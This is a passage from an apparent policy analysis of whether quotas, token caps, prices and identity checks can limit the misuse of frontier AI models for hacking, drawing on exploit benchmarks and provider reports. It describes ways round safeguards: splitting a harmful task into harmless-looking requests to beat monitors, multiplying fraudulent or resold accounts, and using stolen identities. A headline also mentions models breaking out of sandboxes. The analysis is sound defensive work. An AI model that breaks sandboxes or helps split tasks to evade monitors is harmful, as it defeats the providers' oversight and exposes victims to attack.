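The cost per success fell quickly during 2026. ENTER.CO's Spanish-language article *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 such exploits in July for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. By October the cost per exploit had fallen by almost 60%. In a separate campaign against kernelCTF, a Google programme that pays researchers for Linux kernel exploits, the newer system produced 21 valid exploits for $32,936, or nearly $1,570 each. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports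 that GPT-5.5-Cyber had earlier produced 24 exploits. The rise from 24 to 166 in July and 948 in October partly reflects spending, since the October run cost more than twice as much as July's.

Scores on ExploitGym, which now has 869 flaws, rose too. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports a score of 341 (39%) for Anthropic's November model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and notes that some of the flaws are impossible to exploit. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports 48.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber and 32.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. The companies may have used different time limits and settings, so small differences between their models' scores mean little.

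The table gives average attempts per success for the tests that allow the calculation. The ExploitGym average is based on the assumption that the attacker tries a new flaw on each attempt.

| Task | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Best later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit any of the supplied Firefox flaws | 125 | 1.4 | 1.02 (Mythos 5.1) |
| The same, without the two easiest flaws | no full exploits | 23 | not reported |
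| Exploit a particular supplied flaw (ExploitGym) | 60 | 5.7 | 2.1 (GPT-6 Cyber) |
| Find a new flaw and gain full control | none in about 7,000 | 700 | 49 (Mythos 5.1, different targets) |

### Why harder tasks still need retries

When models solve nearly everything in a test, researchers replace it with a harder one. By April, Mythos Preview had succeeded in all ten trials at each of 35 challenges from Cybench, a set of hacking competition problems, and Anthropic wrote that the test was no longer informative enough. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* attributes some of the early disagreement about Mythos Preview to the same problem. Scores were close to the maximum on many of the first tests that people used to compare it with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which hid how much better Mythos Preview was at writing exploits. ExploitBench and ExploitGym then revealed the difference.

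ExploitBench was useful for only a few months. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 100% on it but 39.0% on a version that testers had rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Both versions involve the same kind of work, so a 100% score on a fixed set of flaws is a poor guide to whether a model can exploit the next flaw an attacker chooses. The model may have scored higher on the older flaws because they were easier or because their solutions were in its training data.

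Tasks also differ in whether the model can see the source code. Business Today reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks in RemoteExploitBench, which uses business software such as GitLab and PostgreSQL. When it could not see a program's source code, it found only 40.3% of the flaws. Many companies keep their source code private, so an attacker who targets their software may need more attempts than most of these tests suggest.

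Long attacks also need retries because every step has to work. The security testing company Irregular tests models on simulated multi-step attacks. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded in 59% of attempts on average, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios. A limit of one attempt would therefore have stopped roughly four attacks in ten, but a user with several attempts could have completed nearly every scenario.

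Defenders also make the remaining tasks harder. In Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead says that each round of work with Anthropic's models left "fewer, subtler bugs to find" in Firefox. If the models hadn't improved, each new bug would have taken more attempts than the last. But so far the models have improved faster than the bugs have become harder to find. Grinstead found that Mythos 5.2 discovered roughly twice as many bugs as Mythos 5.1 in similar campaigns, and OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 more Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity.

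Models are also becoming able to do tasks that recently seemed out of reach. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol could find bugs in Firefox and in Chromium, the basis of Chrome, and produce some of the components of an exploit, but never a complete attack. By September, OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra could find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The UK's AI Security Institute tracks the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, in February 2026 the institute shortened its estimate of how long this length takes to double from eight months to 4.7, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

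Retries have become rare on tasks that were hard a few months earlier but remain common on the tasks that are hard now. Quotas limit misuse less than this might suggest, because an attacker can choose the easiest task that serves their purpose. A criminal who is willing to break into any company with outdated software needs only a known flaw, which a model may exploit on the first or second attempt. A quota has more effect on someone who has to break into one well-maintained network, where the easy flaws are gone.

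### Evidence outside cybersecurity

No other field has comparable counts of attempts. In Anthropic's main test for dangerous expertise in biology, people complete a research task with the model's help, and experts grade their reports. According to results quoted by Mowshowitz, no report in one scenario, on viruses that infect bacteria, has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that work done with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Both figures help in judging how useful the model is, but neither gives the chance that a plan would work in a laboratory.

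The laboratory trial described in the previous section comes closer because it recorded whether novices finished a sequence of real procedures. But it counted people rather than attempts, and it used models from mid-2025. Success rates are available for some narrow computer-based tasks. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 accurately predicted the structures of 28 of 34 virus protein shells, or 82%. Predicting these structures is legitimate research and at most one step in a harmful task.

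Anthropic also tests whether its models can run online influence campaigns. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range the company associates with its second tier of risk from harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appears to have reached its ceiling and the targets were simulated people. Researchers would have to try to manipulate real people to learn how many attempts it takes to persuade them.

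Checking results in these fields is as expensive for researchers as it is for attackers, so success rates in biology could rise a long way before anyone measured the change. The speed at which the number of attempts needed has fallen in cybersecurity is weak evidence of how fast success rates in biology would rise.

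## Do token caps and prices still bind when one attempt is enough?

A limit on the number of attempts is useless against a model that succeeds on its first, but that one attempt may be very long. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built Zero Energy, a simulated company network, as its hardest hacking test. In December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models broke into it in every attempt they completed. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. A limit of one attempt per customer would not have stopped the model, but a limit of 50 million tokens would have cut off at least half of its attempts before they finished.

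A token cap can therefore still obstruct an attacker whose model rarely fails, if the task is long. Price is a much weaker obstacle, because in the tests with published costs, a success is very cheap compared with what it could earn the attacker.

### Requests and tokens

A single attempt can use very many tokens because an agent rereads its history at every step. If an agent takes 1,000 steps and its history averages 70,000 tokens, the model reads 70 million tokens, although it may write less than a million.

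Anthropic's Start tier, described in the first section, allows 4,000 requests a minute, so all 1,000 steps would use a quarter of one minute's allowance. The tier's token limit would not slow the attempt either, because it allows 500,000 input tokens a minute and GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt on Zero Energy averaged about 79,000 tokens a minute. The tier and the model belong to different companies, so this only compares their scale. A user would reach the $500 monthly spending cap first, late in the third such attempt.

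A cap on requests also hinders weak models more than strong ones. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran agents on 39 hacking challenges from Cybench. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 21 tool calls per attempt, while DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheaper model, averaged 145 and solved slightly fewer challenges.

Whether a token cap stops an attempt depends on which tokens the provider counts. AISI counts everything the model reads and writes, while Anthropic leaves stored text out of its input limit. If 80% of the 73.1 million tokens were stored text, only about 15 million would count under Anthropic's method, and the median attempt would finish well within a cap of 50 million. Either method can work if the provider sets the cap to suit it. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) argues that the two counts stay roughly proportional in long runs, because a model can hold only a limited amount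 of history at once.

An attempt can continue past that limit on history. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) describe AISI agents in which the model replaces older steps with a summary when the history reaches 130,000 tokens, then carries on. To stop a long attempt, a provider has to cap the account's total use.

### What a larger token budget buys

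Evaluators used to give agents small token budgets because older models soon got stuck and wasted the rest. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. In the tests it describes, AISI gave each attempt up to 50 million tokens, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns.

In AISI's tests, the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget. If p is the success rate per attempt and T is the token budget, then over the range AISI tested:

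p ≈ a + b log₂ T

Each doubling of the budget adds about b to the success rate, so going from 1 million tokens to 2 million raises it as much as going from 25 million to 50 million, which takes 25 times as many extra tokens. About 8% of AISI's tasks remained unsolved at 10 million tokens but were solved by a model somewhere between 10 and 50 million.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If attempts are independent, an attacker limited to three has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once with the smaller budget and a 66% chance with the larger one. A provider that limits the number of attempts without capping the tokens in each one may be giving attackers a much higher chance of success than it intended.

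Long attacks need the most tokens. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete "The Last Ones", its simulation of a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation, in three of ten attempts with a budget of 100 million tokens. Its performance was still improving at that limit. A later version finished in six of ten attempts. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model it tested could finish with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

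AISI also compared token use with human working time on 78 cybersecurity tasks and 211 software tasks. For each task, it plotted the fewest tokens used in any successful run against the time a skilled person would need. Token use grew as a power of human time, with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. *Think Fast* (2026) found a steeper relationship for reasoning tokens, which increased about 15-fold when the problems a model could handle took people ten times as long.

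The best argument for token caps is that, unlike attempt limits, they do not depend on the model failing. A long attack takes many tokens even if every step works, because the model still has to explore the network, run commands and read the results. A token cap therefore roughly limits the length of the task, though AISI found a lot of variation around the trend and has tested it only in cybersecurity and software.

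### How newer models change the number of tokens needed

Newer models benefit more from a large token budget. AISI measures this with a model's *80% time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about four hours. Across models released in the past year, the horizon also grew about 60% faster at the larger budget. A provider that tests models only with small budgets would underestimate both what its customers can do now and how quickly that is changing.

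Newer models can also solve some tasks with fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues separated progress into reach (which tasks a model can solve at all), reliability (how often it solves them) and efficiency (how many tokens each solution takes). All three improved on AISI's 71 short cybersecurity tasks. Reach improved on all six sets of tasks they analysed, reliability on five and efficiency on four. AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set. A provider therefore can't assume that each release will need fewer tokens for every task, and has to measure token use on the tasks it is worried about.

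A low token cap can become useless as models grow more efficient. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes six tasks that would each take an expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. AISI had kept the budget low so that it could compare models over time, but it no longer limited the model on these tasks.

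Zero Energy shows a similar change within one family of models. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-6.2 Astra took about a third of the time and cost 61% less. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that it succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which cost about $50. At the median attempt's price per token, $50 buys only about 22 million tokens, so a cap that stopped the median attempt could still let the fastest one through.

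A real attack could need more tokens than these. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. But AISI did not try to minimise tokens, and it thinks better software around the model or human guidance could improve the results.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long, on five sets of tasks outside cybersecurity. On average, the ten shorter attempts were more likely to produce at least one success, but this advantage tended to shrink with newer models. On a small set of hard maths problems, three of the newest models did worse with the budget split across ten attempts. If the same holds for hacking, a limit on the number of attempts would do little to hinder an attacker with a recent model, who would put the whole budget into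 one attempt anyway.

### What a token cap would cost other customers

A cap of about 30 million tokens per task would hardly affect some legitimate work. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of realistic programming tasks, evaluators typically allow up to about 16 million tokens. When McFadyen and colleagues raised this limit to 30 million, the success rate rose by only 0.3 percentage points. On a set of medical questions, every model had stopped improving by 16,000 tokens.

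Other legitimate work is much longer. AISI cites a test by the research group Epoch AI in which a model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing software, a job that would have taken an engineer weeks. Providers also see an account's total use, which isn't neatly divided into tasks. A programmer whose agent completes five 16-million-token tasks in a day uses 80 million tokens, more than GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on Zero Energy, so a daily cap low enough to stop that attack would also stop the programmer. A quota that refills might only pause the attack, since an agent that has summarised its progress can continue the next day.

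Token caps are therefore most useful on accounts that use few tokens, such as those of free users and new customers, where a provider can cap usage well below 30 million tokens a month without losing much business. Caps are hard to use on software companies' accounts.

### Cost per success

A provider can also leave token use uncapped and rely on price to discourage misuse. The relevant price is *cost per success*, which Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* defines as the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. This is the earlier formula for an attacker's expected cost, without the costs of checking results and opening accounts.

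A model that rarely succeeds can still have a low cost per success. In one of Irregular's challenges, which involved misused cryptography, a model succeeded in 1.7% of attempts at $3.81 per attempt, or $224 per success. In a harder challenge, which required exploiting a known flaw and moving through a network, it succeeded in 4.16% of attempts at $40.18 per attempt, or $965 per success. Irregular considers attacks that cost $100 or even $1,000 affordable for criminals with limited resources who can try many targets. Cost per success is a more suitable measure for these criminals than for a government agency attacking one well-defended system, where a single failure could alert the defenders.

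Cost per success depends on when the attacker gives up on an attempt. With a very small budget, almost every attempt runs out of tokens before it succeeds, so the attacker pays for many failures. A larger budget lets more attempts finish, which lowers the cost per success. Beyond some point, the cost rises again because most of the extra tokens go to attempts in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or met a problem it can't solve. AISI and Irregular expected this fall and rise, and both found it in their hardest challenges.

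The table gives an invented example of the same effect. The success rate is zero at 1 million tokens and rises by five percentage points with each doubling. Attempts stop when they succeed or run out of tokens, and a million tokens cost $0.20.

| Token budget per attempt | Success rate | Attempts per success | Tokens per success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 million | 0.7% | 145 | 160 million | $32 |
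| 2 million | 5% | 20 | 39 million | $8 |
| 4 million | 10% | 10 | 38 million | $8 |
| 8 million | 15% | 6.7 | 49 million | $10 |
| 64 million | 30% | 3.3 | 165 million | $33 |

An attacker who pays by the token and can make any number of attempts would choose a budget of 2 to 4 million tokens here. An attacker with only a few attempts would choose 64 million, which costs four times as much per success but needs far fewer attempts. An attempt limit without a token cap therefore still costs this attacker about $25 per success.

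### What successful attacks cost

The published costs per attempt are small. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's attempts of up to 1,000 turns cost less than $1 for easy challenges and up to $20 for most hard ones, though a few approached $100.

Kassianik and colleagues gave each attempt at a Cybench challenge a budget of $2.10. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of the challenges, at a reported cost of $1.16 per challenge solved. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 86.4% at $1.45, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 76.2% at $3.18. These costs appear to be the total for three rounds of attempts divided by the number of challenges solved in an average round. If so, the cost per success by Irregular's definition is a third as high, or about $0.39 for GPT-5.5.

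Refusals stopped other models long before price became a constraint. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117 from an account that OpenAI had not yet verified. Each model's 117 attempts cost less than $2 in total.

Novices can pay these prices as easily as experts. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, returned to hacking challenges from an earlier RAND study. Participants in that study had chatbots from 2025 and eight hours, but almost never solved the harder challenges. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, solved every challenge in less than an hour, with simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking. All the challenges together cost under $20.

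Searching for a new flaw costs more, as the $20,000 search of OpenBSD showed. The price may be too high for a teenager working alone, but it would not be for an organised criminal group.

### What price would deter an attacker

An attacker who wants money has a reason to stop when the cost per success exceeds the expected gain. Bug bounties, which companies pay to people who report flaws, give an idea of what a flaw is worth. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* describes ten challenges modelled on real website flaws. Models from 2025 solved nine of them, six at less than $1 per success and three at $1 to $10. The real flaws behind seven of those nine had earned bounties of $2,000 to $27,500.

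For each of those seven, token prices would have had to rise at least 500-fold before the cost per success matched the bounty. The comparison leaves out some of the attacker's costs, such as building the agent and paying someone to supervise it. Costs also rose by a factor of 2 to 2.5 when the agents had to find their own targets on a large site. But neither adjustment comes close to 500-fold, and an attacker may earn much more from a flaw than the bounty for reporting it.

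A higher success rate makes it even harder to deter attackers through price. If an attempt costs c, succeeds with probability p and brings a gain G when it succeeds, the attacker loses money on average only if c is greater than pG. Suppose breaking into a network like Zero Energy were worth $27,500, the largest of the bounties. To make attacks unprofitable, the provider would have to charge about $275 an attempt for a model that succeeds 1% of the time, but about $27,500 for one that succeeds every time, which is about 160 times what GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt cost.

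Other customers would also pay the higher price per token. A programming task that uses 16 million tokens would cost about $6,000 instead of $37, and hardly anyone would buy it. The provider could raise the price only for hacking requests, but it would have to recognise them, and if it can do that reliably it can also refuse them. Defenders would also pay a surcharge on all security work, because they often have to run the same kinds of tests as attackers.

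Long attacks take many tokens, but the evidence is mixed on whether a tight spending limit on each task hurts attackers more than defenders. Kassianik and colleagues also tested models on a defensive job, investigating a past break-in from a company's records. Raising the limit from $0.80 to $2.10 per task improved Opus 4.8's score by 18.8 percentage points on attack and 2.6 on defence. GPT-5.5 improved by 2.6 points on attack and 6.9 on defence.

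Price also can't deter an attacker who doesn't expect a profit. Someone who wants to damage a hospital or take revenge on an employer is limited only by how much money they have, and at these prices they don't need much.

### How fast the price falls

If a price deters an attacker today, the same money will soon buy much more. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tracked the cheapest model that could reach a given score on a broad index of AI ability. The cost of running the tests at a given score fell by a median factor of 73 a year. The weighted average, excluding one extreme case, was a factor of 27. Ruiloba Portilla also cites Epoch AI estimates ranging from 9 to 900, depending on the benchmark.

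If hacking followed the same trend, an attack that costs $1,000 today would cost about $14 in a year at the median rate, $37 at the weighted rate and $111 at the slowest of Epoch AI's rates. General tests may be a poor guide to hacking. The estimates also differ too much to support a precise forecast, though even the slowest rate would cut the cost by almost 90% in a year.

Competition limits what a single provider can charge. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two models that anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that a 100-million-token attempt at one of AISI's simulated networks cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with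 DeepSeek V4-Pro. These are costs per attempt, so a cheap model that fails more often costs more per success than these figures suggest. Still, a provider that raised its prices to deter attackers would mostly affect attacks that only the newest models can carry out, and only for a few months.

Falling prices also loosen any limit set in dollars, so a $500 monthly cap allows more hacking each year unless the provider lowers it. A token limit loosens only when models need fewer tokens, not when tokens get cheaper, but models are also starting to need fewer. When Irregular assumed the same price per token for both models, GPT-6 Astra's successful attempts cost substantially less than GPT-5.6 Sol's, which implies that they used fewer tokens.

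## Can attackers multiply accounts, and what do identity checks change?

A quota limits a person only if that person can't easily get another account. In 2026, Anthropic described resellers and rival AI companies that used thousands of accounts at once, so extra accounts are available to anyone with enough money. Providers respond by looking for linked accounts, banning them, and checking the identity of customers who want help with risky work. An identity check makes each extra account harder to get. It can also keep a person out before the first attempt, which matters more as models need fewer attempts.

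### Fraudulent accounts and resold access

Anthropic's most detailed description of the problem concerns *distillation*, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

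Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so these developers needed false accounts to use it. But they used far more accounts than the rate limits alone would have required. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, fewer than Anthropic's lowest standard tier now permits in a minute. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek divided its traffic among accounts partly to increase throughput and partly to avoid detection. Lightly used accounts look more like ordinary customers than very busy ones do, and banning one stops little of the traffic.

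The developers got much of this access from commercial services that resell Claude and other models. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Buyers don't need to know how to create false accounts, and the seller can spread the cost of each account over many buyers. The attacker in the earlier example needed about 20 accounts to get one success from a weak model, which is about a thousandth of the number this reseller ran.

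According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and collected its models' answers. OpenAI has since tightened its resale rules. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* reports that, from 20 November 2026, anyone who gives other people direct access to OpenAI's models needs the company's approval. Apps that only use a model for their own features don't need approval. The rule gives OpenAI a clear reason to cut off unapproved resellers, but a reseller that already relies on false accounts is unlikely to apply.

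Attackers can also use access that someone else pays for. The web hosting company Vercel described an attack in April 2026 on the AI chat in its documentation, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Automated traffic reached 1,300 requests a minute, enough to cost Vercel more than $10,000 a day. Vercel limited the request rate for each internet address, but the attackers used so many addresses that the limit was ineffective. Vercel says a check on every request brought traffic back to normal within a day, though it also sells that check.

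In a case like this, Anthropic sees a legitimate business customer whose use has suddenly grown. The price, the quota and any identity check apply to the victim, while the thief pays nothing for the model. Vercel estimates that thieves can profitably resell stolen access at 5% to 10% of the normal price. If thieves resold access to a model as strong as GPT-6.2 Astra, a median attempt on the simulated network Zero Energy, which costs $168 at the normal price, would cost a buyer between $8 and $17.

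### How providers link accounts and monitor users

Anthropic linked the distillation accounts through evidence such as internet addresses, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. It also detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, and saw nearly half of the campaign's traffic switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic has built tools to detect coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts, and it shares technical indicators with other AI developers and cloud companies.

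These methods work best against high volume. Anthropic gives the example of a request for help with data analysis, which looks harmless until tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts. Someone who needs only one success leaves no such pattern. A ban partway through a distillation campaign still keeps the developer running it from collecting the remaining answers. But once an attacker has a working exploit, a ban achieves very little unless the attacker needs the model again.

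Misuse can be hard to see even when it all comes from one account. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) studied attackers who spread a harmful task over several requests that each look harmless. They used 50 difficult biology questions that models with strong safety training usually refuse. GPT-5 gave the right answer 1.3% of the time when asked directly. When the researchers spread each question over several requests and had a weaker model combine the replies, they got the right answer 51% of the time. The questions were multiple choice, so some of the correct answers were lucky guesses. But the attack needed no more than 12 requests per question, and hardly any paying customer would accept a quota that low.

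Brown and colleagues then tested how well automated monitors could recognise these requests. They scored each monitor by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen harmful request as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. Llama Guard 3, a small safety classifier that anyone can download, scored 0.60 on the covert requests and 0.71 on more conventional attempts to get around refusals. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised the scores to 0.76 and 0.89, so the covert requests remained harder to catch.

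A monitor that reads one request at a time lacks the information it needs to detect harm that comes from combining requests. Brown and colleagues therefore built one that gives a model up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from a user's history, to judge whether the user seems harmful. The retrained Llama Guard improved only slightly, from 0.76 to 0.79. Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, improved from 0.71 to 0.86, presumably because it was better at connecting related requests. All these monitors raised many more false alarms when harmful requests made up a small part of a user's history. The models date from 2024, and providers today can use much stronger ones.

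False alarms are a serious problem because so few users are attackers. Suppose a provider has a million customers, 100 of them attackers, and its monitor flags half of the attackers and 1% of everyone else. It would flag 50 attackers and about 10,000 innocent customers. The provider can't reasonably ban them all, so someone has to review the cases. An attacker who needs only a dozen requests may finish before the review starts.

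Monitoring users also depends on knowing which requests come from the same person. Brown and colleagues accept that an attacker could switch between accounts, but note that each new account costs something and that the switching itself may look unusual. They also cite Anthropic's 2025 report on a cyber espionage campaign in which the attackers split their intrusions into requests that each looked plausible. Anthropic banned the accounts involved. Brown and colleagues suggest that providers verify identity or payment more strictly, which would make disposable accounts more expensive and keep more of each person's history in one place.

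### The two jobs of an identity check

An identity check raises the price of each account. If a check raised the price from $100 to $1,000, the 20 accounts in the earlier example would cost about $20,000 instead of $2,000. For an operation with 24,000 accounts, the same increase would add more than $21 million. But an attacker whose model nearly always succeeds needs only one account, so the check would add only $900.

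A check can also stop someone from making any attempt. The provider can turn away people it has banned before, and people who can't show a good reason for wanting help with exploits. Others may decide not to try, because once they have shown a passport, investigators could later connect their requests to their name. This protection remains when one attempt is enough, because it doesn't depend on the model failing.

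Identity checks deter only attackers who fear the consequences. Brown and colleagues cite the soldier who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, after asking ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. He would presumably have passed a document check. Government hackers also have little to fear if their own country protects them.

A provider also can't learn from a document check alone why a customer wants to write an exploit. For cybersecurity, OpenAI and Anthropic therefore keep strict safeguards on ordinary accounts and relax them for customers who prove their identity and describe legitimate work.

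### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. By April it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026).

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives examples of how its three levels of access differ. When a user with an ordinary account asks for a program that demonstrates a published flaw, GPT-5.5 declines to write the exploit and offers defensive help instead. For a verified defender, it writes the exploit and a vulnerable test server to try it on, but it declines to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserves for specialised work such as authorised penetration testing, runs the exploit against the live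 website when asked.

OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, and did not intend it to be much more capable. A customer's status therefore determines how much of roughly the same ability they can use. Similarly, in hacking tests by Kassianik and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol refused most attempts from an unverified account.

Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individual applicants must show a government ID and pass know-your-customer checks through the identity company Persona. OpenAI also considers other signals, such as the condition of the applicant's device. Since 1 September 2026, individual members have also had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, a cryptographic credential stored on a physical device such as a USB security key. Members who don't set one up return to standard access.

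The document check connects the account to a real person, and the passkey makes it much harder for anyone else to log in. A thief who tricks a member into revealing a password still can't get in without the device. A buyer would need the device too, which makes verified accounts harder to sell. The passkey can't prevent a member from logging in and making requests on someone else's behalf, so OpenAI still has to monitor what verified accounts do. For the same reason, OpenAI may restrict its more permissive models where it can't see the conversations, such as when it has agreed not to store a customer's data.

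### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work because the same skills can fix a flaw or exploit it. The programme loosens those blocks for approved customers. In October 2026, Anthropic merged it with Project Glasswing, which had given selected organisations access to Claude Mythos, and divided the combined programme into three tiers. The table is based on Anthropic's guidance for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*.

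| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
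| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individuals who apply for Defense Access need an original government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations provide their legal name, address and registration number. Red Team Access requires much more evidence. For example, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with professional certificates and document recent work for a client. Applicants for the two higher tiers must also confirm that they run background checks on staff and control the devices they use.

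Anthropic also tries to make stolen access less useful. Software usually connects to a model with an API key, a long password that works for anyone who has a copy. Defense Access customers must currently use keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December they cannot use keys at all. Customers in the higher tiers already cannot use them.

Anthropic tested the tiers by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt each of ten multi-stage hacking challenges from the CyScenarioBench benchmark five times. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports the results. Without membership, the safeguards blocked all 50 trials at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 trials at some point and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none and the model completed 34.

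With the same model and the same number of attempts, changing only the customer's membership status raised the success rate from zero to 68%. For the customer without membership, five attempts were no better than one. The benchmark doesn't test how long a determined attacker would take to find a request that gets through, so the zero success rate applies only to straightforward attempts.

The Defense Access result is harder to interpret. Every trial that avoided a block succeeded, so the safeguards were the only obstacle. If the success rate was 8% on every challenge, someone with ten attempts at one challenge would have a 57% chance of succeeding. But as with the Firefox total, the successes could all have come from a single challenge, so the result doesn't show how much a quota adds in this tier. It would also help to know how far the blocked trials got, because an attacker might be able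 to use a half-finished attack.

With Red Team Access, a success took about 1.5 attempts on average. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives the model's success rate without any safeguards as 67.6%, which is also about 1.5 attempts per success. Some blocks remain in this tier, including on deploying ransomware, but on these challenges members had the model's full ability. An attempt limit would do very little to stop an impostor with this access. Anthropic says the results give it confidence that it can share these abilities safely. The results show that the safeguards work differently across tiers, but they don't measure how well Anthropic screens applicants.

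### Stolen identities and insiders

An attacker may get through verification with someone else's documents, as the Frontier Model Forum warned. Some groups already have practice at this kind of deception. Brown and colleagues cite an OpenAI report on people who used its models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. When Anthropic investigated the distillation campaigns, it found that fraudsters had most often exploited its arrangements for educational accounts, start-ups and security research programmes. The abuse of security research programmes is worrying because providers now grant their most permissive access through programmes like these.

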